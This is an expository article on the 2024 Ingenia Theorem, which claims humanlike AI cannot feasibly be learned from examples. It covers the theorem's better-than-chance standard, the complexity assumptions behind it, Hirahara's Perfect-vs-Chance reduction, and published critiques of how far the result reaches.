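# The better-than-chance standard in the 2024 proof that humanlike AI cannot feasibly be learned

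## The 2024 theorem and the learning problem it describes

The better-than-chance standard is the test a computer program must pass in a 2024 theorem about artificial intelligence. According to the theorem, no feasible machine-learning method can produce a humanlike AI program from examples of what people do. In the mathematics, this standard replaces the word "humanlike", and it is very low. The program picks one behaviour in each situation, and it passes if its picks are slightly more likely than random ones to be things a person might do.

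The theorem comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues. The peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published it online on 27 September 2024. The six authors work in cognitive science, computer science and philosophy. They call their result the Ingenia Theorem, after a fictional engineer.

Van Rooij and colleagues challenge the attempt to use machine learning to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system with the breadth of a human mind. A chess program only has to handle a fixed board and a small set of rules, whereas a person can play the game, work out why the opponent left the room angry, and later use the episode in a novel. Some AI companies describe AGI as close and inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from their theorem that this is false, and that anything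 engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", a system that looks humanlike in casual use but fails under rigorous testing. They extend the conclusion to single broad capacities such as language or reasoning. Much of the paper is about the consequences for cognitive science, where some researchers now treat trained AI systems as models of human thinking.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" accepts computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, so its argument doesn't depend on machines lacking consciousness or some other human quality. If cognition is computation, then some program produces human behaviour, and a humanlike AI is possible in principle. The paper argues that no one could find such a program from examples in a realistic amount of time. Similarly, a safe with a hundred-digit combination can be opened, but a thief trying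 combinations one by one could not realistically expect to find the right one.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under better conditions than any real engineer. Dr. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution, D, which represents the whole pattern of human behaviour, whether of one person or of a finite group. Each sample pairs a situation with a behaviour that a human showed in it, and the samples contain no errors or bias. Companies mostly scrape real training data from the internet without its context, and nobody can be certain who did what in response to which circumstances. Dr. Ingenia may also use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

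Van Rooij and colleagues first state the task informally. Given a way of sampling from D, Dr. Ingenia must find an algorithm whose behaviour is approximately like D, "for some meaning of 'approximate'". Nobody can prove a theorem about a task stated this loosely, so the authors make each part exact and call the resulting formal problem AI-by-Learning.

Each situation is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of m bits. Suppose a pedestrian stands at a crossing. Three bits describe the situation: the first is 1 if the light is green, the second is 1 if a car is near, and the third is 1 if the pedestrian is late. That gives eight situations. Two bits encode four behaviours, with 00 for waiting, 01 for walking, 10 for running and 11 for turning back. In the situation s = 110, the light is green, a car is near and the pedestrian is not late. Suppose some people wait in this situation,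 others walk, and nobody runs or turns back. The set of suitable behaviours, written B_s, then contains 00 and 01, and the samples (110, 00) and (110, 01) can both occur in D. A program returns only one behaviour for 110, and it succeeds if that behaviour is in B_s. By assumption, B_s never contains every possible behaviour, so every situation has at least one behaviour that would be wrong.

The program's length also cannot exceed a limit, K, which can be thought of as the memory Dr. Ingenia has available. Buying more memory raises K, but K is always a definite number. At the crossing, a lookup table with eight rows of two bits each would be enough. But each extra bit in the description of a situation doubles the number of rows, so 100-bit situations would need about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, too many to store in any memory or fill in by sampling. Dr. Ingenia therefore needs a compact rule that also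 gives suitable behaviours in situations missing from the samples.

The theorem places few restrictions on the kind of program. Dr. Ingenia chooses a class of algorithms, which must be rich enough to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines (devices that move between a fixed number of internal states). The theorem also covers the case in which every program in the class runs quickly. The difficulty then lies entirely in finding the program, so the theorem would hold even if human thinking were perfectly efficient.

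### What makes a problem intractable

"Intractable" is a term from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Theorists usually count a method as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. At n = 10, a method that takes n³ steps and one that takes 2^n steps take about the same number, 1,000 and 1,024. At n = 100, the first takes a million steps and the second about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that performs a billion steps a second would finish the first in a thousandth of a second and the second in about forty trillion years.

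Drawing a sample takes at least one step, so a polynomial-time learner sees only a polynomial number of samples. If there are 2^100 possible situations, it sees a tiny share of them. Intractability describes how the required resources grow with input size, so it does not rule out success on small inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that AI-by-Learning may be solvable for trivially simple situations, but say that situations of real-world complexity require astronomical resources.

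Very few natural problems can be proved to have no polynomial-time method, so theorists compare problems with one another instead. The usual reference point is a class called NP, which contains the problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, even if solutions are hard to find. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) gives schedules and routes as examples. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

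To show that a problem is NP-hard, one can use a reduction, which is a quick translation of a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. For example, it is NP-hard to take a list of who knows whom and find a group of a given size in which everybody is a stranger to everybody else. Swapping "knows" and "does not know" throughout the list turns this into the problem of finding a group in which everybody knows everybody else. A fast method for finding groups of mutual acquaintances would therefore also find groups of mutual strangers fast, so finding mutual acquaintances must be NP-hard too. In the Ingenia Theorem, the known hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance, which is to decide whether some short program predicts the data perfectly or no short program beats guessing. The proof shows that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance fast.

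This kind of hardness is worst-case hardness, which means that no fast method gets every instance of the problem right. It leaves open how many instances are difficult, or which ones. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the NP-hard problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A fast method exists when the formula is a list of conditions that each involve only two variables. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, points to good tools that solve, or nearly solve, many practical instances of SAT and of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities). On this view, a hardness proof is a reason to try other approaches, though textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up.

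Each instance of AI-by-Learning consists of one distribution and one size limit, so the theorem rules out a learning method that works for all distributions. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes the appendix of the 2024 paper, which requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution". The theorem leaves open whether the distribution of actual human behaviour is one of the hard ones, and Guerzhoy's main objection concerns this question.

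### The assumption behind the theorem

Like nearly all results of its type, the theorem is conditional. If every problem in NP had a fast method, being NP-hard would be no obstacle. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method (P ≠ NP), but as Maier recounts, nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. AI has settled an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which states that some polynomials cannot be computed by any efficient sequence of additions and multiplications. Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of it some four hours apart in November 2026. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported both proofs along with the view of Varun Kanade, a researcher at Oxford, that the P versus NP question still needs new mathematical methods.

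The Ingenia Theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because chance enters the argument in two places. Dr. Ingenia's learning method works from random samples and has to succeed only with some probability. The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance also rests on a translation from other NP problems that uses random choices. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that the underlying problem is NP-hard "under randomized polynomial-time" reductions. A fast learner would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for NP, which sometimes err but can be run repeatedly to make the chance of error as small as one likes. To reach a contradiction, one has to assume that no such algorithms exist, which is written NP ⊄ BPP. Zhang, commenting on the forum LessWrong about a different learning problem, described this as the assumption that NP-complete problems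 (the hardest problems in NP) have no polynomial-time solution even with randomised algorithms. Few complexity theorists would dispute it. Most expect that randomness saves little time, in which case the stronger assumption is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

Under this assumption, the theorem shows that no polynomial-time method can solve the learning problem for every distribution D and size limit K. Solving it means finding, with more than negligible probability, a program within the size limit that meets the better-than-chance standard, whenever such a program exists.

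### From "approximately" to "better than chance"

Van Rooij and colleagues apply this result to today's AI systems, all of which came from processes that finished in a feasible amount of time. They reason that since no feasible process solves AI-by-Learning, these systems must fall short of even the theorem's low standard and "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately".

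In the informal task, a program must behave approximately like a person. In the formal task, it only has to choose suitable behaviours slightly more often than random guessing would. At the crossing, two of the four behaviours are suitable, so a random guess succeeds half the time, and a program that succeeded 51 times in 100 would do better than chance. Hardly anyone would call that program humanlike, and the paper does not claim that it is. The paper sets the bar this low on purpose, as a concession to Dr. Ingenia, because if an engineer cannot manage even this much, a closer likeness is out of the question. But the theorem is about programs that do slightly better than chance, while the conclusion drawn from it is about programs that behave approximately like people. The argument therefore depends on how much the difficulty of the first task implies about the difficulty of the second.

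## The standard set for the fictional engineer, and why it is called a concession

Van Rooij and colleagues express the better-than-chance standard as an inequality. With probability at least δ(n), the program A that Dr. Ingenia's method finds must satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the program's success rate. A(s) is the behaviour the program returns in situation s, ∈ means "belongs to", and Pr is the probability when s is drawn at random from D. On the right, |B_s| is the number of suitable behaviours and |B| is the number of possible ones, which is 2^m, so their ratio is the chance level. The program must beat that level by at least ε(n), which may change with n, the length of the situations.

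The success rate is an average in which common situations count more than rare ones. Suppose situation 110 makes up 60 per cent of what happens at the pedestrian crossing, and every situation there has two suitable behaviours out of four. A program that returns a suitable behaviour for 110 and an unsuitable one everywhere else scores 0.6 against a chance level of 0.5. It passes with an advantage of 0.1, although it does the wrong thing in seven of the eight possible situations.

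The left side of the inequality averages over all situations, but the chance level on the right is for a single situation s. The inequality is therefore consistent as written only if every situation has the same number of suitable behaviours. If the numbers vary, the obvious repair is to average the chance level too. For example, if half the situations have one suitable behaviour out of four and the other half have three, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time in the first half and 75% in the second, so the average chance level is again 0.5.

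The score does not depend on how often people choose each suitable behaviour. If 95 pedestrians in 100 wait and five walk, a program that always walks scores as well as one that always waits. A program could pick the rarest human behaviour in every situation and still have a perfect success rate.

### Room for failure in the learning and in the program

The standard has two separate tolerances, δ(n) and ε(n). Because the learning method will sometimes draw an unhelpful batch of samples, it only has to produce an acceptable program with probability δ(n). An acceptable program is one that beats chance by at least ε(n). Suppose that δ(n) is one in a hundred, ε(n) is one in a thousand and the chance level is one half. Dr. Ingenia could then run the method a hundred times, throw away ninety-nine useless programs, keep one that succeeds 501 times in 1,000, and still meet the standard.

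Allowing a small δ concedes little, because Dr. Ingenia can try again. If one run in 10,000 produces a passing program, 10,000 runs give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one, and 46,000 runs give about 99 per cent. Dr. Ingenia also has to recognise the good program by testing each candidate on fresh samples. This testing takes some care when several behaviours are suitable, since a program that walks where the sampled pedestrian waited may not have made a mistake. The proof avoids this problem by using situations with two possible behaviours, only one of which is right.

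Rerunning the program does not increase a small ε. A finished program that returns one fixed behaviour for each situation will return the same behaviour on every run, even if that behaviour is unsuitable.

In their summary of the theorem, van Rooij and colleagues describe both tolerances as "slightly better than chance" requirements. That description fits ε, which the formula adds to a chance level, but it fits δ less well because the formula contains no chance level for finding a program. δ only has to be non-negligible, so a method that nearly always fails can meet the requirement.

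### What "non-negligible" means

Van Rooij and colleagues call a quantity non-negligible if it is at least 1/n^d for some fixed number d, however large, once n is large enough. Advantages of 1/n² and 1/n^10 are both non-negligible, although at n = 100 the first is one in ten thousand and the second is 10^−20.

Noticing even the larger of these advantages would take a great deal of testing. In N trials with a success rate near one half, luck alone typically moves the observed rate by about 0.5 divided by the square root of N. With 100 million trials that is 0.00005, so an advantage of 0.0001 is twice the typical variation, which is roughly where statisticians start to take a difference seriously. Somebody who judged one behaviour every second, without sleeping, would need a little over three years to complete that many trials. An advantage of 10^−20 would require about 10^40 trials, and a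 machine that had run a billion trials a second since the Big Bang would have completed only a tiny fraction of them. Yet 10^40 is 100^20, a fixed power of n, so a theorist would still count this as a polynomial amount of testing.

Nobody can tell whether an advantage is non-negligible by looking at its size for one value of n. Compare three quantities:

| Advantage | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
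|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 10^−4 | 10^−6 | 2.5 × 10^−7 |
| 1/n^10 | 10^−20 | 10^−30 | 9.8 × 10^−34 |
| 2^(−n/10) | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 7.9 × 10^−31 | 6.2 × 10^−61 |

At n = 100, the advantage in the bottom row is the largest of the three, almost one in a thousand. But it is the only negligible one, because it halves with every ten extra bits and so eventually drops below 1/n^d for any d. By n = 1,000 it is already below 1/n^10.

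Because the definition applies only "once n is large enough", the advantage at smaller n does not affect whether it counts as negligible. An advantage of zero for every n up to a million, and of 1/n from there on, is non-negligible. An advantage of 0.4 up to a million and zero afterwards is negligible, although a program with that advantage would look excellent in any test that people are likely to run. The term therefore describes a learning method that keeps producing programs for longer and longer situations. People can measure a single finished program's advantage on situations of one length, but that measurement does not settle whether the method's advantage is negligible.

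### A threshold from cryptography

The threshold comes from cryptography. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined secure encryption by what an eavesdropper with limited computing time can guess. The eavesdropper knows that an encrypted message is one of two texts and has to say which. Flipping a coin gives the right answer half the time. The encryption is secure if no polynomial-time eavesdropper does better than that by more than a negligible amount. Here n is a measure such as the length of the key.

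The standard is this strict because repetition can make a small advantage usable. Suppose a general encrypts the same order, "attack" or "retreat", 10,000 separate times, and an eavesdropper guesses each message correctly with probability 0.51. If the errors are independent, the majority guess is right about 98 per cent of the time. In general, turning an advantage of 1/n^d into near certainty takes around n^(2d) repetitions, a polynomial number and therefore feasible for the eavesdropper. A negligible advantage would take more than any polynomial number of repetitions.

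(Cryptographers have a stricter word for the property in the 2024 paper. An advantage of 1/n for even n and zero for odd n is not negligible in their usual sense, but it doesn't stay above 1/n^d once n is large, so it fails the paper's definition. Textbooks often call the paper's version "noticeable".)

A cipher designer wants an eavesdropper to do no better than chance, and ε measures how far the cipher falls short of that ideal. When the same threshold defines success at imitation, the goal is reversed. The ideal is a success rate near 1, and a program that knows nothing about people would perform at chance. An imitator with an advantage of 0.01 over chance is therefore close to useless, although a cipher that gives an eavesdropper the same advantage in a single guess is close to perfect.

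Repetition also helps the eavesdropper, who can pool many weak guesses about one secret, but it hurts an imitator, whose mistakes accumulate over a series of situations. If a program's replies are suitable 51 per cent of the time, independently at each turn, it will complete a twenty-turn conversation without an unsuitable reply about 1.4 times in a million. With random guessing at 50 per cent, the figure is about 0.95 times in a million.

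The low standard strengthens the impossibility theorem, because proving that even a tiny advantage over chance is out of reach rules out more than proving that a large one is. Dr. Ingenia has the role that an eavesdropper has in cryptography, and the theorem takes its technical sense of "success" from that field, where even a slight advantage for the eavesdropper is a serious security failure.

### The easy-test argument

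Van Rooij and colleagues chose the standard to get a "reliable lower-bound" on the difficulty of building humanlike AI in the real world, meaning that the real task is at least this hard and may be harder. They therefore make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real engineer's wherever they can, and they call the resulting requirement on the program an "extremely low bar". They list five concessions: (a) unbiased sampling; (b) clean data; (c) a free choice of method, which need not even be machine learning; (d) the two tolerances, δ and ε; and (e) a guarantee that a program meeting these low requirements exists.

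The idealisations of the data in (a) and (b) are real concessions, because clean, unbiased samples cannot make Dr. Ingenia's job harder. An engineer who has such samples can always spoil them by adding errors or discarding some kinds of situation. So any method that works on spoiled data would also work for Dr. Ingenia, provided that Dr. Ingenia can imitate the spoiling quickly.

The guarantee in (e) makes the search easier by ensuring that there is something to find. Under computationalism, the candidate is the program behind human behaviour. That program must still fit within K, so the guarantee restricts the problem to cases where K is large enough for some passing program.

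The better-than-chance standard is lower than humanlikeness, so if no fast method can meet it, no fast method can produce humanlike programs either. If an engineer had a fast method that turned samples of human behaviour into humanlike programs, it could be applied to Dr. Ingenia's samples. The resulting program would easily pass the better-than-chance standard, so the method would solve AI-by-Learning. This would contradict the Ingenia Theorem, which states that no fast method does so.

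Van Rooij had argued before that a lower standard does not necessarily make a problem easy, in a 2011 letter with Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham. The letter was about Bayesian models of the mind, which treat thinking as calculation with probabilities. Critics had complained that the calculations were intractable, and some modellers answered that people only approximate them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij replied with existing proofs from computer science that the approximate calculations were intractable as well. Modellers who appealed to approximation therefore still had to show that the approximation itself was feasible.

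Even beating chance can be intractable, as a well-known result about logical formulas shows. Take a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false variables to have a specified value. A random setting of the variables satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average, because only one of the eight possible settings of three variables violates a given condition. In work published in 2001, Johan Håstad proved that doing better than seven eighths by any fixed margin is NP-hard, even for lists whose conditions can all be satisfied together. Guessing therefore satisfies 87.5 per cent of the conditions on average, but no polynomial-time method can guarantee 88 per cent unless P = NP.

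### What the argument needs

Failure at the formal task implies failure at the real one only if every humanlike program passes the standard, the formal task is no harder than the real one in any other respect, and both tasks use the same data.

A perfect imitator passes. It always returns a behaviour that a person might show, so its success rate is 1, and it passes if the chance level plus ε(n) is at most 1. Because B_s never contains all 2^m behaviours, the chance level is at most 1 − 1/2^m, which leaves a gap of at least 1/2^m for ε(n). Since m is fixed, the gap does not shrink as situations get longer. At the crossing, where m = 2, the gap is at least 1/4, so an ε(n) of 1/n fits once n reaches 4.

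Both details are necessary. If m grew along with n, and people might do anything except one particular thing in each situation, the gap would be 1/2^n. Even a perfect imitator would then beat chance by only a negligible amount and fail the standard. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow ε to be any non-negligible function, including a constant 0.6, which would require a success rate of 110 per cent if the chance level were one half. The theorem is trivially true for such an ε because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent, so it is interesting only when ε is small.

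Imperfect imitators mostly pass too. Suppose a program does something no person would do in one situation out of ten. It scores 0.9, which is enough unless nearly every behaviour is suitable. For rich behaviour the chance level is typically close to zero. If a reply takes 100 bits to encode and a million replies would be suitable, a random guess succeeds about once in 10^24 attempts, so the standard reduces to giving a suitable reply with a frequency of ε(n). That is an undemanding requirement for anything that deserves the name humanlike. (Whether programs that nobody would call humanlike also pass is a different matter, and the easy-test argument doesn't depend on it.)

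The argument less clearly covers "human-level" AI, which van Rooij and colleagues include in their conclusion. A system might match people's abilities without behaving as people do. It might play chess moves that no person would consider, or prove theorems by methods no mathematician would use. If those behaviours fell outside B_s, the system would fail a test of likeness despite being human-level. The argument covers such systems only if "human-level" implies behaving in ways people might.

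Guerzhoy accepts that the paper simplifies Dr. Ingenia's problem in some ways but objects that it does not prove the formal task meets the condition of being no harder in others. Without that proof, Guerzhoy concludes, the result is not a real lower bound. Guerzhoy's example is the range of data that the learner must handle, but the size limit in the formula, K, may be another. A program one bit longer than K does not count. At the crossing, a 16-bit lookup table might behave exactly like a shorter rule, but if K is 12, the table fails. A company whose model turns out twice as large as the smallest possible one can buy more memory. If Dr. Ingenia does the same, the larger limit makes a new instance, and the method still has to handle the old one.

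Dr. Ingenia also learns only by sampling. A real engineer can choose what to ask a person, follow up an odd answer, and run an experiment designed to separate two explanations. Being able to ask questions can make learning much easier. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can learn finite-state machines, a simple class covered by the theorem, in polynomial time if it can choose inputs, ask for the right outputs, and get counterexamples to wrong guesses. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that random examples alone are not enough, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Questions probably don't help as much with richer classes such as logical circuits, so this doesn't refute the theorem. But the "any means or methods" allowed in (c) do not include asking questions, so in this respect Dr. Ingenia is worse off than a real engineer.

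Perfect sampling doesn't answer Guerzhoy's main objection, that human behaviour may not be one of the theorem's hard cases. There are patterns that no fast method can learn, even from noise-free examples. If human behaviour has structure that makes it easier to learn than the worst case, the formal test is harder than the real one in the most important respect, and an engineer can conclude little from failing it.

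### How the claim reads in later work

Later restatements of the conclusion by the same authors usually omit the standard. *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 preprint by Van Rooij and Guest, cites the theorem for the claim that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". In a more careful footnote, they apply the theorem to prediction "in a domain-general sense" and allow that AI may predict or mimic what people do on well-circumscribed tasks.

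In the version of *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* that *Current Directions in Psychological Science* published in June 2026, the main text is closer to the footnote. "Cannot possibly" has become "cannot realistically", and the claim is now that the systems fail to approximate people in any reliable "domain-general" way. This wording suits an intractability result better. Other restatements are less cautious. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news item about the article, van Rooij says that technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, however many resources they use. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, cites the 2024 paper in a passage on "mathematically impossible displacements of humans", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

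None of these formulations includes chance level, and omitting it changes the claim. A program that behaves suitably 80 per cent of the time, where guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time, beats chance by 30 percentage points, but most people would not consider it close to human. "Not even close" could be true of this program, while the 2024 paper's statement that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard" would be false of it.

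## The perfect-or-chance problem: why the proof can use so low a standard

The proof can use the better-than-chance standard because it starts from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem known to be hard. In that problem, the best short program is either always right or practically no better than a coin toss. Finding a short program that clearly does better than chance therefore shows that the best one is always right.

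An instance consists of a length limit k and a source of random pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit to be predicted from it. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

- Perfect: some efficient program of length at most k predicts y correctly with probability 1.
- Chance: no program of length at most k is right with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−c)), even if it may run for ever.

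Here c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. (The papers call it δ, but they also use δ for Dr. Ingenia's probability of finding a good program.) If c is 0.5, the excess over one half is 2^(−√n), which is 1 in 1,024 at n = 100 and about 1 in 10^30 at n = 10,000. Guerzhoy transcribes the bound as 1/2 + 1/2^n, which would make the excess about 1 in 10^30 at n = 100. The difference doesn't affect Guerzhoy's objections, but it does affect how long the strings must be before the proof works.

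Van Rooij and colleagues describe Perfect-vs-Chance as somewhat unnatural, with no special connection to human cognition. They also warn that because the two cases are so far apart, the problem looks easier than it is. Testing one program is easy, but if k is 300, there are about 2 × 10^90 programs of that length, and the chance case holds only if every one of them fails.

Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard. This answered a question Ker-I Ko had raised in the early 1990s about how hard it is to learn short efficient programs. Ko had also shown that most of the usual proof techniques could not establish NP-hardness.

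### A secret that short programs cannot read

The gap between the two cases comes from secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. Suppose a bank wants to split a secret bit, b, so that its manager and either of two clerks can recover it together. The bank tosses a coin to get a bit r and gives r to the manager. Each clerk gets r + b, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The manager and a clerk recover b by adding their bits. The manager alone has only a random bit, and so do the two clerks together, because they hold the same bit. A group without both the manager and a clerk can only guess, and will be right exactly half the time.

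Hirahara turns this kind of scheme into a prediction problem. Each party has a long random key that stays the same across examples. For each example, the source draws a new secret, splits it into shares and encrypts each share with its owner's key. To encrypt a one-bit share, it draws a fresh random string as long as the key, counts the positions where both the string and the key have a 1, and flips the share if the count is odd. With the key 1011 and the random string 1101, the count is two, so the share stays the same. The random strings and the encrypted shares make up x, and the secret is y.

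A program that contains the manager's key and one clerk's key can decrypt both shares, so it predicts the secret every time. If each key is 10,000 bits long, the program needs about 20,000 bits plus a little code. A 15,000-bit program has room for one key and half of another, but the half key doesn't help, because the missing half can still flip the share. Such a program does no better than chance, apart from a tiny advantage that the encryption allows.

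In the bank example, it is easy to see that the smallest group that can recover the secret has two members. With hundreds of parties and a complicated rule about who may recover the secret, finding the smallest group is NP-hard, and so is even roughly estimating its size. In Hirahara's reduction, k leaves room for a certain number of keys. The instance is a perfect one if a group of that size can recover the secret, and a chance one if every successful group is much larger. A fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore also solve the NP-hard problem about groups.

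### From a learning method to an answer

Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They treat each x as a situation and y as the only suitable behaviour out of two, so the chance level is one half. They set the size limit K equal to k. The procedure runs the learning method many times, tests each resulting program on fresh samples, and keeps the one with the best score. It answers "perfect" if that score is clearly above one half and "chance" otherwise. It must also discard any program longer than k, since longer programs may do well in the chance case too.

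Suppose n = 100, c = 0.5, and δ and ε are both 0.01. In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run of the method has at least a 1 per cent chance of producing a program that is right 51 per cent of the time. With 460 runs, the chance of getting at least one such program is about 99 per cent. In the chance case no allowed program is right more than about 50.1 per cent of the time, however often Dr. Ingenia runs the method.

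The natural cut-off is halfway between the two figures, at about 50.55 per cent. With 264,000 test samples for each program, a standard bound on sampling error puts the chance that any of 460 useless programs passes the cut-off below 1 per cent. The whole procedure needs about 121 million test samples and gives the right answer about 99 per cent of the time in either case.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of runs grows as 1/δ and the number of test samples per program grows as 1/ε². If δ and ε are both 1/n³, this means roughly n³ runs and n⁶ samples per program. At n = 1,000, that is 10^18 samples per program, which is impractical, but the growth is still polynomial in n.

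If the theorem required programs to be right 99 per cent of the time, the procedure would be the same but need fewer test samples. Lowering the requirement to 51 per cent, or to 1/2 + 1/n^d for any fixed d, adds only a polynomial amount of testing, so the better-than-chance standard does not weaken the proof.

This would not work with every hard problem. Imagine a version of Perfect-vs-Chance in which short programs could be right up to 90 per cent of the time in the second case. A learning method that produced programs that were right 51 per cent of the time would not help tell the two cases apart, because such programs could exist in both. To prove a theorem from that version, van Rooij and colleagues would have had to require more than 90 per cent accuracy from Dr. Ingenia.

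Most earlier results had a gap of this less useful kind, though with smaller margins. Hirahara notes that they generally left a fixed margin above one half, and knew of no earlier result with an exponentially small one. With a fixed margin of one percentage point, one could show only that beating chance by more than one point is intractable. Even the second main theorem in Hirahara's paper, which concerns much shorter inputs, has a margin of 1/n^a for some fixed a. An advantage of 1/n^(2a) is smaller than that margin but still non-negligible, so a learner could meet the better-than-chance standard without separating the cases. The first theorem has a margin below every non-negligible advantage when n is large enough. It could hardly be much stronger, since either the program that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 is right at least half the time.

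### How large n has to be

Suppose that c is 0.5 and the learning method guarantees an advantage of 1/n². At n = 100 the guaranteed advantage is 1 in 10,000, but a useless program in the chance case may have an advantage of almost 1 in 1,000. A program from the chance case could then score higher than the method's program from the perfect case, so the test cannot tell the two cases apart. At n = 256 the guaranteed advantage and the bound on useless programs are both 1/65,536. At n = 400 the guaranteed advantage is about six and a half times the bound, so the test works.

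If the guaranteed advantage is 1/n^10, the crossing point is about n = 20,500. The crossing point also depends heavily on c. When c is 0.1, the bound on useless programs stays below 1/n² from n = 7 on, but when c is 0.9, it falls below 1/n² only when n reaches about 4 × 10^21.

Hirahara proves the theorem for every c, so c can be small, but smaller values make the hard instances longer. In the full proof, each key is at least (2pq)^(2/c) bits long, where p is the number of parties and q is the number of bits in a share. With ten parties and three-bit shares, c = 0.5 gives keys of about 13 million bits and makes every x about 389 million bits long. With c = 0.1, the keys would have about 4 × 10^35 bits, which is more than any computer could store.

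For strings of 389 million bits, 2^(−√n) is far smaller than any advantage in the examples above, so the crossing point at 256 isn't a practical obstacle for the instances in the proof. But these instances are enormous even when the secret-sharing problem behind them is small enough to solve by hand. Harder problems, with hundreds of parties, lead to even longer strings. There may be shorter hard instances that the proof doesn't construct, but the theorem gives no value of n at which AI-by-Learning becomes infeasible. It therefore leaves open how complex situations must be before learning requires the astronomical resources that van Rooij and colleagues expect.

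### Lenient about accuracy, strict about length

The proof depends on the size limit K as much as on the accuracy requirement. Hirahara remarks that finding some rule that fits the data is easy. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter one exists.

In the bank example, the right prediction is always the sum of certain bits of x, again with 1 + 1 counting as 0. These bits are the manager's encrypted share, one clerk's encrypted share, and the bits of their random strings at positions where the keys have a 1. A rule of this type is called a parity function. Each x has 30,003 bits: three random strings of 10,000 bits and three encrypted shares. The learner must work out which of them belong in the sum, and each example gives one equation about this. Gaussian elimination, the school method of solving simultaneous equations by cancelling one unknown at a time, finds a suitable set of bits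 from about 30,000 examples, plus a few dozen to be safe. This takes on the order of 30,000³ steps, or about seven and a half hours at a billion steps per second.

The resulting program is about 30,000 bits long because it needs one bit for each position in x to record whether that position belongs in the sum. It predicts perfectly, but it doesn't count if the limit is 21,000 bits. Dr. Ingenia then has to find the shorter program with just two keys.

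One could try every pair among three parties, but 500 parties form about 2 × 10^69 groups of 50, which is far too many to try. Suppose each key has 10,000 bits and each share has ten. A program with 50 keys would take 500,000 bits and one with all 500 keys would take 5 million, while a single x has about 50 million. Hirahara's keys are much longer, but x grows in proportion to their length.

This holds for every instance in Hirahara's construction. Each x includes, for each party, random strings at least as long as that party's key, so all the keys together are never longer than one x. A program that contains all the keys can always recover the secret. If K is about the length of a single situation, with some allowance for the code, a perfect program exists in both the perfect case and what used to be the chance case, and Gaussian elimination finds one quickly in both. At that size, the instances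 that make the theorem true for a small K are among the easiest to learn.

For a fixed source of data, raising K can therefore make the task harder and then easier. While K is too small for any successful group of keys, there is no good program for Dr. Ingenia to find, so nothing is required. Once the smallest successful group fits, a good program exists but may be infeasible to find. When K reaches the length of a situation, the task becomes easy.

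Van Rooij and colleagues think of K as memory that Dr. Ingenia can buy. They argue that engineers who expect machine learning to produce human-level AI implicitly assume that their approach will keep working as K grows. On this picture, more memory means a bigger problem of the same kind, and the theorem does provide hard instances for every memory size. But in the instances from Hirahara's proof, a situation has to be at least roughly as long as the program, or the extra memory removes the difficulty.

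In real systems, the program is usually longer than a situation. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2012 image classifier as an example of a large model. Its roughly 60 million parameters take up 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits each, and each input image has about 1.2 million bits, so the program is roughly 1,600 times as long as a situation. For Hirahara's instances to be hard at that K, each situation would need more than about 1.9 billion bits.

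The theorem still holds if the limit on program length is relaxed a little. In the 2024 paper's statement of Perfect-vs-Chance, the chance case covers programs of length at most k. In Hirahara's published theorem, it also covers programs longer than k by a factor that grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. The task would therefore remain intractable even if Dr. Ingenia were allowed somewhat more memory than the shortest perfect program needs. This partly answers the objection that a program fails for being one bit too long.

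Other data stay hard to learn however much memory Dr. Ingenia has. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), cryptographers can use a short secret key to build a function whose outputs look random to every polynomial-time observer. If the behaviours in the samples came from such a function, no feasible learner could predict new ones non-negligibly better than chance, whatever the length of its program. As Hirahara recounts, Leslie Valiant noted in 1984 that cryptographic assumptions make learning hard even when the form of the answer is unrestricted.

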